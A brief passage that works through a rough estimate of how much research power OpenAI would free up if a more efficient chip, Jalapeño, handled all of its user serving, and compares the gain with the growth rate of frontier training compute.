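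For a rough estimate of the benefit, suppose OpenAI split its power equally between research and serving users, as it roughly did with its computing in 2025, and Jalapeño took over all the serving, doing 1.7 times as much work per watt as the chips it replaced. Serving the same number of users would then take 29% of the power instead of 50%, leaving 41% more power for research. Frontier training compute, growing 5-fold a year, increases by that much in about two and a half months.
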